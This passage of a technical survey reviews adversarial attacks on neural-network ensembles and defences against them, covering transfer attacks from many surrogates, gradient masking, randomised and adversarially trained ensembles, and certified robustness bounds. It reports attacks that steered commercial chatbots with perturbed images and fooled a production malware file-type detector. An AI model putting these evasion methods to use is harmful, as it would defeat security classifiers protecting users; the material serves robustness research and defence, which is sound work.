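Adversarially trained networks appear to share more weaknesses than ordinary networks do. Transfer attacks between them succeeded only 5.8% of the time, but even attacks with full access to the target succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. Depending on the pair, transfer attacks were about a tenth to a third as successful as attacks with full access. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes this to adversarially trained networks relying more on recognisable parts of objects, which other networks also use, whereas ordinary networks rely more on narrow cues of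 their own.

Adversarial examples can also transfer well between ordinary networks with closely related designs, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. But a shared design does not guarantee this, since adversarial examples barely transferred between the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

Whether two models count as related may even depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks on detectors of manipulated images. Transfer depended more on whether the detectors shared an underlying network design for one attack, and more on whether they shared pretraining and training data for the other. Mixing designs may therefore protect an ensemble against one attack but do little against another.

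### Competing explanations of transfer

Researchers disagree about why different networks share weaknesses. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes several explanations. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which lets many small changes to the input add up. If two networks have learned similar weights, the same changes add up in both. Another explanation is that decision boundaries are fairly flat near the data, so a step straight across one network's boundary also crosses another's if the two boundaries face the same way.

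Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the data themselves contain patterns that predict the label but are easy to disturb. Networks trained on the same data would learn the same fragile patterns, and an attacker could alter them without changing what a person sees.

Stevinson and colleagues add an explanation based on superposition, which is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as networks often do. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others. An attacker can combine many of these small side effects to push the output toward a wrong class.

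They tested this with small linear networks that had to pass evidence for seven classes through only two hidden units. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, networks with different seeds arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, the arrangements were more alike and transfer rose to 33%. A stronger pattern of correlations across all classes made the arrangement nearly the same in every network, and transfer reached 98%. In networks with as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

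This experiment shows that the same architecture can have weaknesses that are mostly specific to each network or mostly shared, depending on the data. When the inputs are independent, the interference differs from seed to seed, so averaging many networks should cancel much of it, but if the inputs were strongly correlated, the interference would remain in the limit predictor.

Real images seem closer to the correlated case. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds. But this correlation measures how similar the networks' final layers are, while the three transfer rates come from the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that every adversarial example needs it.

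The explanations can all be partly right. An ensemble averages out weaknesses that come from random choices during training, but not those that come from the data, which all members share.

### More surrogates

An attack on one network exploits that network's own peculiarities, because the search does not penalise perturbations that fail on other networks. Low transfer from a single surrogate therefore does not prove that networks share few weaknesses. An attack that uses many surrogates relies more on the weaknesses they share.

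In the linear example from the discussion of random noise, an attacker who steps against the average weights of N surrogates needs a perturbation of length √(1+9/N) to move an unseen member to its decision boundary. The length is 3.16 with one surrogate, 1.38 with ten and 1.04 with a hundred. An attacker with full access to the member would need only 0.32.

Against an unseen ensemble with very many members, the attacker needs perturbations of the same lengths as against a single unseen member, but full access would reduce the length only to 1. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a large ensemble much less than it protects a single network. The covering argument extends this conclusion to nonlinear members. Two large ensembles trained separately by the same procedure approach the same limit predictor, so an attacker who can train one has almost a copy of the defender's.

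Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of transferable adversarial attacks that use model ensembles in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They consider the population of all models that a training procedure could produce. The attacker wants the perturbation with the highest average loss over this population but can only maximise the average over the surrogate models. They prove that the resulting perturbation's average loss over the population falls short of the maximum by at most twice the largest gap between the two averages over all candidate inputs. The attacker thus needs the same uniform convergence as the defender, with surrogates in place of ensemble members.

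For squared error, they also split the average loss over the population into two parts:

average loss = loss of the average prediction + variance of the predictions.

The limit predictor is the average prediction over the population of models. A perturbation can therefore transfer well either because it fools the limit predictor or because it makes their predictions vary widely.

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three image collections: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They used up to 18 of these networks at a time as surrogates to attack a ResNet-18. Adding surrogates consistently made the attacks more successful. As the attack proceeded, the variance was only about a tenth of the loss, so transferable perturbations worked mainly by making the average prediction wrong.

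### A logarithmic law and its limits

Liu and colleagues tested larger numbers of surrogates, with public image classifiers instead of networks trained for the purpose. They collected 64 surrogates of many designs and attacked seven other networks, using 100 photographs and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An attack counted as a success only if the target gave the label the attacker wanted, such as "cat" or "ship". From 1 to 64 surrogates, the success rate followed

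success = α log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target and on the label. Each doubling of T thus adds the same number of percentage points. A rise of 30 points from one surrogate to 64, for example, would be five points per doubling. Measured success rates typically differed from the fitted lines by about five or six points, and small groups of surrogates varied considerably depending on which models they contained.

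The logarithmic law must eventually fail because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Liu and colleagues also show that if the surrogates were independent random draws from one population, the attack's average loss would approach its best possible value, with a gap proportional to 1/T. The loss would therefore level off at the same rate as the benefit of adding ensemble members. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that public models are not independent draws, so the theorem does not predict where the logarithmic rise would end.

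Adding more of these surrogates, none of them defended, also made the attack more effective against defended targets. Success increased by more than 20% against two adversarially trained networks and by more than 30% against DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean the input. With more surrogates, the perturbations also looked increasingly like the object the attacker wanted the target to identify, which suggests that the attack relied less on peculiarities of individual networks and more on features they all use.

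Liu and colleagues used 12 versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to attack commercial chatbots of 2024. GPT-4o mentioned a cat in 58% of its descriptions of images perturbed toward "cat" at a budget of 8/255, and in 99% at 16/255. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 56% and 91%. The rates for "car" were much lower, at 22% and 52% for GPT-4o. Large perturbations begin to resemble the target object, so some of the success at 16/255 may come from a pattern that a person could also see.

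### Private seeds and private keys

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested Magika, a neural network that Google uses in Gmail to recognise file types. Magika helps decide which malware scanner examines an attachment, so a wrong file type can send a malicious file to the wrong scanner. The surrogates and the target came from the same training procedure. The study used 1,130 files of 113 types and measured perturbations by the number of changed bytes, an ℓ0 budget.

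An attacker with the network's exact weights could make it misidentify the file type in 90% of cases by changing ten bytes. When the attacker had only one surrogate, trained in the same way with a different seed, ten-byte changes worked in 35% of cases. Retraining the network and keeping the new weights private would have stopped more than half of these attacks. But as Nasr and colleagues trained more surrogates with different seeds, the success rate approached that of an attacker with the exact weights. In the linear example, no number of surrogates could match full access against a single network, because most of that network's weakness is specific to it. Networks trained like Magika evidently share most of their weaknesses.

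Other differences between surrogate and target only increased the number of surrogates the attack needed. If the defender secretly changed which parts of a file the network reads, attackers could train surrogates on many possible choices. With up to 4,096 surrogates, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also trained the public network so that its gradients differed from those of the private one. This helped against a single surrogate, but much less once the attacker trained many more in the same way.

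One defence held up better. It used a secret key and a single round of AES encryption to scramble a file's bytes before they reached the network. An attacker with 512 surrogates, each with its own key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of these successes were ordinary mistakes caused by changing so many bytes. More rounds of encryption reduced accuracy on normal files, and an attacker who obtained the key and the weights could still succeed.

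The key probably works better than a private seed because it changes what the network receives. Networks with different seeds receive the same bytes and learn to rely on similar patterns. With a different key, the same change to a file reaches the network in a different form, so a perturbation that works on average over many keys may have little effect against the key in use.

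## Ensemble defences under strong attacks

Researchers have proposed many kinds of ensemble as defences against adversarial examples. Several had high robust accuracy in initial tests, but it fell sharply once other researchers designed attacks specifically for each one. Often the ensemble had made adversarial examples harder for a standard attack to find, but the examples still existed.

### How an ensemble can hide its gradient

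*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines *gradient masking* as the case where a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. The gradients may be close to zero or point in an unhelpful direction.

A very confident network can mask its gradient by accident. Suppose the raw score of the correct class is 20 higher than that of the only other class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is then about one 500-millionth of its maximum, and 32-bit arithmetic may round it to zero. If it does, an attack that follows the gradient leaves the image unchanged, even if the network misclassifies a nearby image.

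Averaging can have a similar effect even when no member masks its own gradient. Suppose an attacker can move an image a distance t in either direction along a line, and two networks have the margins 1 + 3t − 4t² and 1 − 3t − 4t². Each network's nearest error is at a distance of 0.25, on opposite sides of the image. The averaged margin is 1 − 4t², which reaches zero at a distance of 0.5, so averaging doubles the distance to the nearest error. But at the original image the two slopes, 3 and −3, cancel. An attack that starts there has a gradient of zero and may find no error at any distance, although a small random first step would reveal the slope.

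The claim that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks rests on this kind of cancellation. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set, and it averages the predictions of many networks drawn from that distribution. Ginevra Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that, with unlimited data and very large networks, the gradients of the sampled networks average to zero, which would protect the averaged prediction from gradient-based attacks. Their experiments on small images of digits and clothing supported this. But in *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that fairly simple attacks fooled Bayesian networks trained with several current methods. They also found errors in earlier experiments that had seemed to show robustness.

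Even an average gradient of exactly zero rules out only changes proportional to the size of a very small step. In the example with two networks, both margins contain the term −4t², so averaging does not remove it. The error at a distance of 0.5 therefore remains however many such networks the ensemble has.

Simple checks can expose a masked gradient. With an unlimited perturbation budget, an attacker can replace the whole image, so robust accuracy should fall to 0%. When *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran such an attack on a network that reads marks on ballots, accuracy was still 16%, which showed that the attack had failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends testing the final defence with an adaptive attack and scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each fool 30% of the images, with no overlap, robust accuracy is 70%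 against either attack alone but 40% when scored by image.

### Combining weak defences

Some defences alter the input or look for signs of tampering. Each may be weak alone, but a designer might combine several in the hope that each will stop attacks the others miss. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations against an attacker who knows the complete defence.

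Feature squeezing runs the same classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. If the predicted probabilities differ too much, it flags the image as adversarial. The two alterations seem complementary, because reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. In its original evaluation, feature squeezing had a reported detection accuracy of 99.74% on an equal mix of normal and adversarial images, but the attacks took no account of the defence.

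He et al. first attacked each alteration separately and found an adversarial example for every image they tried in the four settings below. The table shows the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations for handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Alteration | Images | Length without the alteration | Length with the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colour levels | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 |
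| Eight colour levels | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing over 3 × 3 pixels | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Smoothing over 2 × 2 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |

Reducing the colour levels forced the attacker to use perturbations about three to four times as large, though still small. Smoothing gave no protection. The full detector was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

Warren He and colleagues also defeated an ensemble of specialist classifiers and a combination of three detectors that were not designed to work together. Evading all three detectors required barely more distortion than evading the strongest one.

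If a system rejects every input that sets off any of its detectors, the attacker needs one perturbation that evades them all. The smallest one that works is at least as large as the smallest one that evades the strongest detector. Combining detectors improves on that minimum only if perturbations that evade one detector tend to set off another, but He and colleagues found that their adversarial examples transferred across several defences.

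Two or three components may be too few. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed version of the data, and combines them by voting or a similar rule. No small set of transformations worked well against every type of attack, but the results suggested that a larger and more varied set could handle attacks that small sets did not. This evidence concerns how different attacks affect different transformations, but an adaptive attacker can look for one perturbation that fools most of the classifiers. If one exists, adding more classifiers of the same kind makes the wrong vote more certain.

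### Training members to disagree

Networks that train independently on the same data may have the same weaknesses. A designer can train them together and reward disagreement, but disagreement about the correct class would reduce accuracy. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, therefore reward disagreement only about the wrong classes. If a photograph shows a cat, every member should give "cat" the highest probability, but one member might give most of the remaining probability to "dog" and another to "truck". A perturbation that pushes the first member towards "dog" should then be less likely to push the second one the same way.

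One measure of an ensemble's diversity treats each member's probabilities for the wrong classes as a vector, scaled to length 1. The diversity is the squared volume spanned by the vectors of all K members. For two members, it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if both members divide probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if no wrong class receives probability from both.

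During training, the members minimise their usual cross-entropy minus the reward

α × (entropy of the averaged prediction) + β × log(diversity),

where α and β set the strength of each part, and entropy measures how widely the averaged prediction spreads its probability over the classes. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity part has no effect on the best solution by itself. If α is zero, every member does best by giving the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves nothing for the members to disagree about.

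This measure of diversity also limits the size of the ensemble. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each vector has nine entries, and ten or more vectors in nine dimensions always span a volume of zero. The method can therefore reward diversity among at most nine members.

Pang and colleagues (2019) reported that their ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones against several standard attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. These included Pang and colleagues' method and an ensemble that mixed networks of very different numerical precision. No single strategy worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers have to tune the attack to each defence.

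The diversity reward may be weak because it applies to predictions on the training images. It does not directly limit how quickly predictions change near those images, so the same small perturbation can still make every member misclassify an image.

### Averaging over layers and resolutions

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan built an ensemble inside a single network in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024). The network receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, each with added random noise. Small classifiers attached to several of its layers make separate predictions, and a rule named CrossMax combines them. They reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These figures were remarkably high for a network that had not trained on adversarial examples.

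CrossMax prevents one very confident layer from determining the answer. Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" the scores (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 20). A plain average would favour dog because of the third layer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which gives (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here. Finally, it uses one of the higher-ranked values for each class as that class's score. With the second-highest value, cat gets 0 and dog gets −2, so the answer is cat.

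The same rule also limits what an attacker can learn from the gradient. In this example, cat's score of 0 stays the same under small changes, and dog's score of −2 depends only on the second layer, so the gradient contains no information about the other two layers.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found clear signs of masking. Their plots of the loss around an image showed many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random noise fixed. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

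They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at the same budget, averaged over ten runs. Each attack from the third row to the sixth extends the one before it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer standard gradient attack | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Aimed at a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
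| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More computation and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two attacks for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples. Those examples also fooled the original network, which still used CrossMax. If CrossMax had provided real protection, many of them should have failed against that network, so CrossMax's main effect was to hide the gradient.

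Averaging the gradient over more random draws of the noise made the attack stronger up to about 100 draws, with no consistent improvement after that. Adding ensemble members has similarly diminishing returns for the defender.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had pointed out that attacks on their network produced perturbations that looked like the target class, as they often do for robust models. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this for some images, but such perturbations evidently do not guarantee that a network is robust. They tested networks trained with the published code, which had a robust accuracy of 62% under AutoAttack. They did not test the larger or adversarially trained versions, which were not public. An earlier version of their evaluation contained an error that allowed perturbations ten times as large as the budget. Fort found the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected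 version.

### Drawing one member at random

An ensemble can also answer each query with one member drawn at random. This takes no more computation per query than a single network, and the attacker cannot know which member will answer. In 2020, Rafael Pinot and colleagues used game theory to argue that a randomised classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one. They trained such an ensemble and reported that its robust accuracy was about 15% higher than that of a single adversarially trained network.

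Their attack followed the gradient of the members' average loss, a natural choice when the defence picks a member at random. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that, even for linear classifiers, this attack can miss adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. In effect, it attacks a blend of the members, which can be harder to fool than any single member.

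An ensemble picks at random between two linear classifiers with margins x₁ and x₂. The image is at x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1.2. An attack along the average gradient lowers each margin by 1.2/√2, or about 0.85, and fools neither classifier, so the measured robust accuracy is 100%. An attack that uses the whole budget on x₁ lowers that margin to −0.2, so the ensemble gives a wrong answer half of the time.

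Averaging the two margins would have protected this image, because the averaged margin reaches zero only at a distance of √2, or 1.41. With K classifiers of this kind, each responding to a different direction, the distance grows to √K. Choosing one classifier at random also works better as K grows, but the benefit is smaller. A budget of 1.2 can fool only one of the K classifiers, so accuracy under attack is 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classifiers and 90% for ten. Real networks share some weaknesses, so neither improvement would continue indefinitely.

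Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack on randomised ensembles, which draw a member at random to classify each input, and tested it on CIFAR-10 with five network designs. Under this attack, the two-member ensembles had lower robust accuracy than a single adversarially trained network. The attacker has to choose one perturbation before the draw, so a randomised ensemble's true robust accuracy cannot be lower than the average of its members' robust accuracies. At least one member of each pair was therefore probably less robust than the single network.

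Dbouk and Shanbhag also warn against combining random draws with training that pushes the members' gradients apart. Such training makes the average gradient less useful to the attack, so it can raise measured robustness without making the ensemble safer.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) shows that a test's result can depend on the ensemble's members. When all the members had the same architecture and ordinary training, a standard gradient attack found perturbations that worked on all of them. The same attack did poorly against a random draw from more diverse members. AutoAttack was effective against that random draw too, lowering accuracy to slightly below the members' average robust accuracy.

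If a perturbation is fixed in advance, drawing one member at random gives the right answer exactly as often as a single member does on average, whatever the ensemble size. A random draw therefore has neither the advantage nor the drawback of a large majority vote.

### Adversarially trained ensembles

Adversarial training has held up much better than these defences. It changes how each member responds to a perturbation, so the ensemble does not depend on the members' weaknesses cancelling out.

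In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), Yian Deng and Tingting Mu proved that, under certain conditions, an ensemble of adversarially trained networks makes fewer errors on difficult examples than a single such network. Based on this theory, they distributed examples that challenge the whole ensemble among its members during training, which improved existing ensemble defences by up to 17%.

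Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, also concentrate on difficult examples, and their reasoning resembles the proof of Condorcet's theorem. Suppose members a, b and c vote on an image. If b and c agree, a cannot change the result, but if they disagree, a decides it. While training a, the method therefore gives extra weight to images on which b and c differ. The weight is

exp(μ × |h_b − h_c|),

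where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that b and c give to the correct class, and μ sets the strength of the effect. With μ = 5, equal probabilities give a weight of 1, and a difference of 0.6 gives a weight of about 20. The weight multiplies a penalty on how much a's prediction changes between the clean image and its adversarial version. In a preliminary experiment, applying the penalty only to images on which b and c agreed did not improve robustness.

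The adversarial examples target the whole ensemble, but each member updates its weights using its own loss. Li and colleagues argue that members trained only on attacks against themselves leave weaknesses in the combined prediction. The table compares their method with earlier ones at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Ensemble training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
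|---|---|---|---|
| Different gradients (GAL) | 79.64% | 34.70% | 15.96% |
| Disagreement on wrong classes (ADP) | 84.19% | 36.05% | 15.81% |
| Different and smoother gradients (TRS) | 80.38% | 39.06% | 18.11% |
| Different fragile features (DVERGE) | 85.38% | 44.27% | 18.88% |
| Best earlier method (FASTEN) | 81.21% | 47.71% | 22.32% |
| Collaborative, favouring clean accuracy | 89.14% | 46.74% | 24.16% |
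| Collaborative, favouring robustness | 85.74% | 51.75% | 27.72% |

The collaborative method had the highest robust accuracy on both collections. Adding its weighted penalties to three of the older methods (ADP, GAL and TRS) raised their accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by about seven to nine percentage points. These ensembles average probabilities without random noise or a rule like CrossMax, so there is less reason to suspect that hidden gradients inflated the results, although a tailored attack could still lower the accuracy.

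The table compares ensembles only with other ensembles, so it does not show how much of their robustness comes from having several members. The best single model on the RobustBench list reaches 75.28% at nearly the same budget. That model differs from the ensembles in much more than the number of members, but the gap suggests that better training of individual models can improve robustness more than coordinating ensemble members has so far.

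### When some members are weaker

Two tests from 2026 compare ensembles directly with their members. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) studied detectors that classify network traffic as normal or malicious. Alatawi used eight attack methods to alter malicious traffic records to fool one neural network, then tested 14 other detectors and three ensembles on these records. The ensembles combined some of the detectors that had done best on unaltered data. One took a majority vote, one averaged probabilities, and one used another model trained to combine the members' outputs.

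The table shows balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on normal and malicious traffic, for test data that included the altered records.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 0.91 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 |
| Three ensembles, average | 0.87 |
| Nine ensemble members, average | 0.85 |
| Neural network targeted by the attacks | 0.78 |

The ensembles did slightly better than their average member but worse than their two best members. LightGBM is itself an ensemble of trees, so the result counts against these particular combinations more than against ensembles in general. Each ensemble also included the neural network that the attacks targeted, so the attacker had full knowledge of one member.

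The ensembles classified between 52% and 60% of the altered records as normal traffic. Alatawi gives two average evasion rates for the single detectors, 41% in the abstract and 56% in the main text, so it is unclear whether combining the detectors made evasion easier or had little effect.

When the attacks were used separately, combining detectors made strong attacks succeed more often and weak ones less often, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for perturbations chosen in advance. The three attacks that transferred best had median success rates of 82% to 88% against single detectors. Against the ensembles, two of these succeeded 98% and 95% of the time, while two attacks that transferred poorly succeeded 13% and 9% of the time.

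An ensemble of LightGBM models trained on adversarial records did far better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.98 and only 3% of the altered records passing as normal. But the altered records in training and testing were made by the same eight methods to fool the same network, and the ensemble had a separate class for them. Its score therefore shows that it recognises these attacks, and an attacker who adapted to the ensemble might evade it much more often.

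Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that weak members had a more extreme effect. They worked with LLaVA, a language model that receives images as features computed by a vision encoder network. Some versions had two encoders. The table shows CIDEr scores, which measure how closely the model's captions match those written by people. Higher scores mean a closer match, and they can exceed 100. The attacker had full access to the model and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

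| Vision encoder | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adversarial training | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| FARE, CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning | 117.9 | 61.1 |
| AdvXL-G, large-scale adversarial training | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| AdvXL-H, large-scale adversarial training | 108.4 | 93.8 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 |

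Each mixed pair was only slightly more robust than its weaker encoder. Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raised the score on clean images by 15.5 points but lowered the score under attack by 75 points. Averaged over three tests under attack, the pair answered 17.9% of questions about images correctly, compared with 41.3% for AdvXL-G alone and 18.5% for CLIP alone.

A likely explanation is that the language model had learned to rely on CLIP. The pair scored almost the same as CLIP alone on clean images, so the language model probably used mostly CLIP's features, and corrupting those was enough to ruin the caption. Unlike a majority vote, this system did not limit how much one encoder could affect the output. Shared weaknesses cannot explain the result, because the two encoders had almost none. When Malik and colleagues gave the AdvXL-G version images altered to fool the CLIP version, its caption score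 was 110.3, practically the same as on clean images.

Two robust encoders avoided this problem, but combining them helped little. Under a stronger attack with the same budget, AdvXL-G scored 76.6 alone, AdvXL-H scored 73.6 alone, and the two together scored 75.0.

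## What can be certified from the members' own guarantees

A model that combines a robust encoder with an undefended one can still be vulnerable through the undefended one, so one robust member is not enough to make an ensemble robust. Even when every member has a certified radius, the ensemble's certified radius depends on how it combines their predictions.

### Voting and the median radius

When an odd number K of members vote between two classes, the majority vote is correct under every perturbation shorter than the median of their certified radii. A member that misclassifies the image counts as having a radius of 0. At least (K+1)/2 members have a radius no smaller than the median. A shorter perturbation changes none of their answers, so the correct class keeps its majority.

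If five members have radii of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.1, the vote is safe up to 0.5. An attacker with a budget below 0.5 may fool the first two members but cannot fool a third. A single fragile or very robust member therefore has little effect on the certificate. For example, raising the largest radius from 1.1 to 10 would leave the certificate at 0.5.

For a fixed image, networks trained with different seeds have independent radii, so as members are added, their median approaches the median over all networks the training procedure could produce. If those radii are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected median is 0.5 for any odd number of members K, and its standard deviation is 0.14 with 11 members and 0.05 with 101, so adding members makes the certificate more predictable but not larger on average. If more than half of all possible networks misclassify the image, the certificate shrinks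 to 0 as K grows.

Certified accuracy over a test set can still change, because Condorcet's theorem applies at any chosen radius. A large ensemble certifies an image if more than half of the possible members do. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three members that each certify 50 of 100 images. If exactly two members certify each of 75 images, the vote certifies all 75. But if all three certify the same 25 images and each certifies another 25 alone, the vote certifies only 25.

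With more than two classes, fewer than half of the members can be enough to certify the ensemble's prediction. Mangal and colleagues certify it at a given radius if the certified votes for the winning class outnumber the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Suppose four of nine members certify "cat", two certify "dog", two certify "truck" and one certifies nothing. Within that radius, an attacker can change only the last member's vote, which gives a rival at most three votes, so "cat" still wins.

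Mangal and colleagues tested this rule with three networks that differed only in their random training choices. In all eight combinations of data, network and budget, the vote certified fewer images than the best single network. The loss was below one percentage point in six of them. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, however, certified accuracy fell from 46.1% to 37.1%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 54.4% to 57.4%. Mangal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the networks being too similar. If similarity were the only cause, the vote would certify about as many images as its members do, so the larger losses probably mean the other two networks were weaker than the best one.

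The median radius can understate the true robustness of a vote, because the attacker has to fool several members with one perturbation. Suppose three linear classifiers each have a radius of 1, and their weights are at right angles. The median is 1, but fooling two of them at once takes a perturbation of length √2, or about 1.41. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bound for a detector of malicious instructions hidden in text, in which several layers of a language model vote. If the attacker has to change the votes of Γ layers, the bound is the Γ-th smallest radius. In general this is only a lower bound on the true radius, although the paper calls it exact. It applies to changes in the model's internal activations, not to changes in the text.

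### Averaging and Lipschitz constants

For an ensemble that averages scores, the members' margins matter as well as their radii. If a member has margin mᵢ, and that margin has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, a perturbation of length t lowers the margin by at most Lᵢt, so the member's prediction cannot change while t is below mᵢ/Lᵢ. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) uses m/(√2 L), where L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole list of class scores, because the difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the list does. A large margin is evidence of robustness only if L is known and small.

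With two classes, the averaged margin is the mean of the mᵢ, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the mean of the Lᵢ. The ensemble is therefore safe up to

Σmᵢ / ΣLᵢ.

The table shows an example with three members.

| Member | Margin | Lipschitz constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Average of all three | 2 | 4.67 | 0.43 |

The ensemble's radius is an average of the members' radii weighted by their Lipschitz constants, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. Here it is well below the plain average of 0.6 because the least robust member has the largest constant. As the ensemble gains exchangeable members, its radius approaches the mean margin divided by the mean Lipschitz constant, both taken over all possible members. Voting would certify the median radius, 0.5.

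A wrong member can do more damage to an average than to a vote. If three members each have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and their margins are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.9, the vote is safe against perturbations of size up to 0.5, but the average only up to 0.03. Averaging does better when one member is confidently right. With margins of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, the average is safe up to 0.23, while the vote is already wrong without any perturbation.

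Adding up the Lipschitz constants assumes that one perturbation can lower every member's margin as fast as possible. In the linear example used for random noise, this method certifies a radius of 0.32 for any number of members, although the true distance to the boundary approaches 1 as members are added. The proof has to use the directions of the gradients to certify any of this gain.

Partial cancellation may not be enough to raise the ensemble's certified radius above its best member's. If members A, B and C are linear and their gradients are at right angles, the sum of the gradients has length √(2² + 2² + 10²), or 10.4, instead of 14. The ensemble's certified radius rises from 0.43 to 0.58, which is still below B's radius of 1.

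### Gradients, margins and smoothness

Yang and colleagues prove conditions for an averaging ensemble to be robust within a distance r. For a given wrong class, let m be the averaged lead of the correct class over it, and let G be the length of that lead's gradient at the image. The proof also needs a smoothness constant β. Moving the input by a distance t may change the gradient of any member's score by at most βt. The ensemble is certain to be r-robust if, for every wrong class,

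G ≤ m/r − βr.

Conversely, if it is r-robust, then for every wrong class

G ≤ m/r + βr.

Both conditions come from following the lead along a step of length r. If the gradient stayed the same, the lead would fall by at most Gr. The gradients of the two class scores can each change, which can increase or reduce the fall by at most βr². The lead is therefore sure to stay positive if m is larger than Gr + βr², and an attacker who steps directly against the gradient is sure to succeed if m is smaller than Gr − βr². Between these values, the theorem does not determine whether the ensemble is robust.

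Linear classifiers have β = 0, as in the earlier linear example. The two conditions then coincide, and the exact radius is m/G. It grows if the members have larger margins or if their gradients point in more different directions, which makes the averaged gradient shorter. If K members have gradients of the same length g and the cosine of the angle between any two is c, the length of the averaged gradient is

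g × √((1+(K−1)c)/K).

This is g times the square root of the shared-variance formula, with c in place of ρ. At equal margins, averaging can therefore increase the radius by a factor of at most 1/√c. With c = 0.5, the radius increases by 15% with two members, by 35% with ten, and by no more than 41% with any number of members.

Yang and colleagues also prove that merging two ensembles that both meet the sufficient condition at radius r gives a larger radius, unless their gradients are parallel. They conclude that more members lead to higher certified robustness. But the proof gives no minimum for the increase, so the radius could still level off as members are added.

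Smoothness matters because βr² can outweigh everything else. The table shows the radius that the sufficient condition certifies when the averaged lead is 0.5.

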